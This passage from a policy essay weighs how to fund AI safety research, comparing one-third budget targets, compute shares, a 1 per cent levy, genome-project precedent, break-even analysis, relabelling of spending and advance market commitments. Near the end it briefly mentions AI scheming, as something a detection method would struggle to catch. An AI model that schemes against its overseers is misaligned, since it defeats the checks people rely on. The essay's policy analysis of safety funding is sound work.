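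If a company's research budget is 90, a third of it is 30 for safety, which leaves 60 for everything else. If safety instead had to get a third as much as everything else, the split would be 22.5 and 67.5. The paper also describes its third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which fits only if about 30 of the remaining 60 goes to capabilities and the rest to something else, such as ordinary product work. A lawmaker would have to choose between these readings.

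The paper's list of eligible subjects is also wide, including robustness, reducing bias, tests for dangerous abilities, and defences against AI-assisted attacks. A company could count a lot of the work it already does to keep customers happy as safety research.

The target has changed since then. In October 2023, Bengio, Andrew Yao and other scientists met at Ditchley Park in England and asked AI developers for the same third, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. In their September 2024 statement from Venice, the scientists asked only for a "significant fraction" of world spending.

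In 2026 the debate moved from money to compute. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that each company devote minimum shares of its compute to customers and to safety research that outsiders can inspect. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests that governments first decide at what point automated research becomes dangerous. Companies that passed that point would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

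A rule for companies would work better if it were based on compute rather than budgets, because processors are easier to count than the hours a researcher splits between safety and products. Requiring companies to use a third of their research compute for safety would still be a large change. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, so it would have to increase that share more than fivefold.

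### What a 1 per cent levy would raise

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by a count the Financial Times made after their first-quarter results. One per cent of that is:

*0.01 × $725 billion = $7.25 billion*

This is about 65 times the $111.2 million in philanthropic and public grants in the most careful tally for 2024, but only about four times what Manifund expects funders to give in 2026. The 2026 figure is the better comparison for anyone deciding on a levy now.

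Capital spending is convenient because listed companies report it every quarter, but it is a poor measure of frontier AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and all four companies buy servers for customers who do nothing risky with them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so the bill would go to the companies they rent from, which might not pass it on. Companies can also lease buildings instead of buying them, or delay purchases until the next tax year.

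A levy on revenue from AI models would apply directly to OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company sold $50 billion of AI services, a 1 per cent levy would raise $500 million. But Google doesn't charge separately for the AI in its search engine, so tax officials would have to estimate how much of its advertising revenue came from AI. The levy would also miss a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally.

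A charge on training compute would catch that company, and a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. The rate would need frequent changes, though. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that training methods become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that pace, a developer could reproduce today's model in two years with 16 per cent of the compute, and the levy on it would fall just as far. (The estimate comes from image recognition, so the figure for chatbots may be different.)

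### Should customers or capability research pay?

Gan's model helps compare a levy on revenue with one on training. In its standard scenario, a company uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 45 per cent for customers and 5 per cent for safety, and develops AI that beats top human experts after 18 months.

If the compute for extra safety research comes from customers, they get less service now, but better models arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have longer to learn before each new danger arrives, but customers wait longer for the finished system and for the processors that research no longer needs. Which loss is smaller depends on how many of those processors can serve customers afterwards. In the standard scenario, taking compute from capability research causes the smaller loss if customers end up with less than 63.5 per cent of the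 compute, and taking it from customers does if they end up with more.

Gan also looked at one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went on uses other than serving paying customers. For such a company, the model favours taking the compute from capability research, even if customers could later use all the processors this freed. That is an argument for a charge on training rather than on sales, although Gan modelled one company's use of compute, not a tax.

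The model assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe without extra safety work. This falls to 51 per cent when customers give up 11.5 per cent of their services over the period to pay for safety. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Nobody has measured these probabilities or how quickly safety research reduces them, so the results are useful for comparing designs but not for predicting how many disasters a levy would prevent.

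In the model, the best policy is to buy a lot of safety research early relative to customer use, because early knowledge protects against every later danger. But a levy on revenue collects most of its money only once the industry is large. A government could fix this by paying for the first few years itself and recovering the cost from the levy.

### The Human Genome Project's 5 per cent

The United States has tied money for a new technology to money for studying its consequences at least once. In 1988 James Watson, who was about to run the American genome effort, announced that part of its budget would go to ethics. The programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) began in 1990 with about 3 per cent of the National Institutes of Health's (NIH) genome money. In 1993 Congress required the NIH's genome centre to spend at least 5 per cent of its budget on such research. The genome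 project finished in 2003, but the rule still applies to the National Human Genome Research Institute.

The programme paid for research on how to get patients' informed consent, how people react to learning their genetic risks, and how insurers might use the results. In 1995 one of its working groups helped write recommendations against genetic discrimination in health insurance. Congress passed some protections the following year and a fuller ban in 2008, which also covered employers but not life insurance. Patients' groups had also lobbied for that ban for years, so it is hard to say how much ELSI contributed.

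A House committee complained in 1992 that ELSI produced studies but had no power over policy. The programme also depended on the genome officials whose project it studied. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired its main working group, resigned in 1996 after disputes over the group's independence.

ELSI shows that Congress can write a minimum share into law and that the share can last for decades. It is weaker evidence on whether the money would make AI safer, because scholars could study genetic discrimination without access to a sequencing machine, whereas many AI safety researchers need access to the models. ELSI is therefore a good precedent for the accounting rule, and its critics give a good reason to put someone other than the capability programme in charge of the money.

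### How effective would the research have to be?

Break-even analysis calculates how much good a programme must do to repay its cost, which is useful when nobody can estimate the benefits with confidence. In March 2026 RAND, an American research organization, applied it to a $10 billion national programme of research on trustworthy AI. RAND tested whether the programme could be worthwhile under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks.

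The simplest version of the calculation, which ignores any benefits apart from avoided disasters, is:

*required fall in probability = cost of the programme ÷ damage from the disaster*

A $10 billion programme pays for itself if it makes a disaster causing $1 trillion of damage one percentage point less likely, or one causing $10 trillion a tenth of a percentage point less likely.

Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* applies the same method to lives, starting with airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, a $400 airbag is worth buying if it prevents a death in at least one car in 25,000. A $10 billion programme costs each American about $29, so it breaks even if it lowers each person's risk of being killed by AI by about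 three in a million.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used this approach in a 2025 paper on AI risk. He concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year could be justified, even if people cared nothing about future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion, roughly 40 times the levy in the example. Jones's last page asks whether a tax on AI processors should pay for safety research. (He is now on leave at Anthropic, as Platypus Economics points out, but wrote the paper before he went there.)

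These thresholds are so low that almost any programme aimed at preventing a large enough disaster would meet them. It is harder to establish whether the research reduces the risk at all. A programme that mostly made AI more capable could increase the risk, and then no estimate of the damage would justify the cost. Break-even analysis is a good answer to the claim that $10 billion is obviously too much, but it can't show that a particular programme would work.

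### Relabelling

Any rule that rewards safety spending gives people a reason to label other spending as safety spending. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, showed how easily this could happen. They combined models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely each of many safety tests correlated with that score across models.

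Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. One such test was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people to repeat common myths. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report a better score for truthfulness, and describe the whole project as safety research. Other tests didn't have this problem. For example, on a test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, more capable models generally looked more dangerous.

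Later work has not clarified the boundary between safety and capability research. Two studies of conference papers, published in 2025 and 2026, disagreed about most of the safety papers they both covered, even though neither research team had money at stake. Gan finds that when safety research also advances capability, this spillover changes which rules are feasible for a regulator.

China gives large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passes a threshold, so they have a reason to label other expenses as research. Using tax records, Zhao Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that relabelled expenses made up about 24 per cent of the research spending these companies declared. That is a serious loss, but it means that most of the declared research was real.

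A funder can limit relabelling by giving money to outside researchers through an independent panel, instead of letting companies certify their own spending. It can also ask for results that rising capability doesn't explain:

*safety gain = change in safety score − change expected from the model's greater capability*

If a model gains ten points on an honesty test, and models with similar general improvement typically gain eight, only two points count as safety progress. This calculation needs enough comparable models and a valid test, so it won't work for every kind of research.

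A flat-rate levy avoids most of the problem, because a company can't reduce its bill by renaming a project. But it charges careful and careless companies the same rate. Fist and colleagues want AI policy to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. Letting companies deduct their own safety spending is one way to do that, but it would again give them a reason to rename projects. A partial deduction, for spending that an outside auditor has checked, may be the best compromise.

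### Could the field spend the money?

$7.25 billion would pay for about 20,700 people at $350,000 a year each, the figure IFP used for the American testing centre. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, of whom about 600 did technical research. His definition is narrow, and many more computer scientists could move into the field, but nobody could hire and supervise 20,000 of them within a year.

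If safety funding grows faster than the supply of researchers, much of it goes into higher pay. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that American government research spending had noticeably raised scientists' wages, so earlier estimates of what the spending achieved might be 30 to 50 per cent too high. AI researchers are already expensive, and a safety fund would have to compete with frontier companies to hire them.

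Safety research has some room to grow, though. The Alignment Project funded about one in 13 applicants, and an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund said that by 2025 the fund had more good applications than it could pay for. Some of the money could also buy compute instead of labour, since Anthropic's experiment with automated safety researchers suggests that a few people could direct many agents, at least on problems with clear tests.

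A levy could start at 0.1 per cent, which would raise $725 million from the same four companies, and double each year until it reached 0.8 per cent in the fourth year. This would give funders time to train people and see which projects worked. According to Gan's model, the levy should rise faster, but the model doesn't include a shortage of supervisors.

Funding that suddenly stops growing also causes problems. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then let it stagnate. Universities had hired staff and put up buildings expecting more growth, and the share of grant applications that succeeded fell from almost a third to about a fifth within a few years. Because AI investment is volatile, a levy on it could leave safety laboratories with similar shortfalls. Saving part of the fund's income in good years would help.

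### Falling behind rivals

The effect of a 1 per cent levy looks tiny, although companies and some politicians will object that a levy helps China or any other country without one. The four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 was 77 per cent higher than in 2025. At that growth rate, spending 1 per cent less puts a company about six days behind where it would have been.

Requiring companies to devote a third of their research compute to safety would slow their other research much more. To get there from 6 per cent, Anthropic would have to cut the rest of its research compute by about 29 per cent. In Gan's standard scenario, research speed changes with the square root of compute, because the last processors a company adds help less than the first. The other research would therefore slow by about 16 per cent. People who want to slow AI down may welcome that, but a government with that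 aim should defend the rule as a slowdown and not as a way to fund safety research.

A levy can be designed to protect domestic companies to some extent. A levy on AI sales within a country would also apply to foreign sellers, as value added tax does. A levy on training would apply only to companies that train there, which would give them a reason to move.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that managing risk can be a competitive advantage. He expects AI accidents to be a normal part of using the technology, and uses four scenarios to explore how the damage affects what countries gain from AI. Even a modest advantage in withstanding accidents could grow into a decisive lead over time. This argument is more convincing for a country than for a company, since a country suffers when its hospitals and banks fail. It also depends on whether the levy funds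 research that prevents accidents or helps people recover from them.

### Paying for effort or for results

Reserving a fixed share of funding for safety research does not guarantee discoveries. A ministry could meet a 5 per cent target every year by funding mediocre projects, and officials would have little reason to cut bad ones because doing so would take them below the target. An AI fund could avoid this by carrying unspent money over to the next year, instead of returning it to the companies, as Finland's nuclear research fund does.

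Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments also use prizes and advance market commitments. In an advance market commitment, funders promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets their specification. In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers got a higher price for their first doses and agreed to supply later ones cheaply.

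A government could make the same kind of promise for a device that shows whether a data centre is training a large model without revealing the model itself. Engineers can test such a device, and several governments might want it. A specification for a method that detects scheming would be much harder to write, because nobody knows how to confirm that the method has caught every case. Payment for results therefore suits tools that buyers can test, while basic research still needs grants and people who can judge them.

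### What current laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but doesn't set an amount they must spend. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster for safe and ethical AI, without reserving any share for safety research. The closest European precedent is probably the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission charge very large online platforms up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide annual profit, though that money pays for supervising the platforms, not for research.

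The reported terms of the White House accord of September 2026 include no budget or share of compute for safety, and nobody could enforce them in court.

An American levy looks unlikely soon. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 American experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds in early 2025. The experts had little optimism about most of the measures and became more sceptical with each round. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term and that progress might depend on states and voluntary measures. The experts answered more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, which has prompted several bills in Congress, so they might be less pessimistic now. But NSF could reserve 5 per cent of its AI grants for a narrowly defined list of safety subjects without waiting for Congress.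 At its spending in the early 2020s, that would be about $40 million a year.
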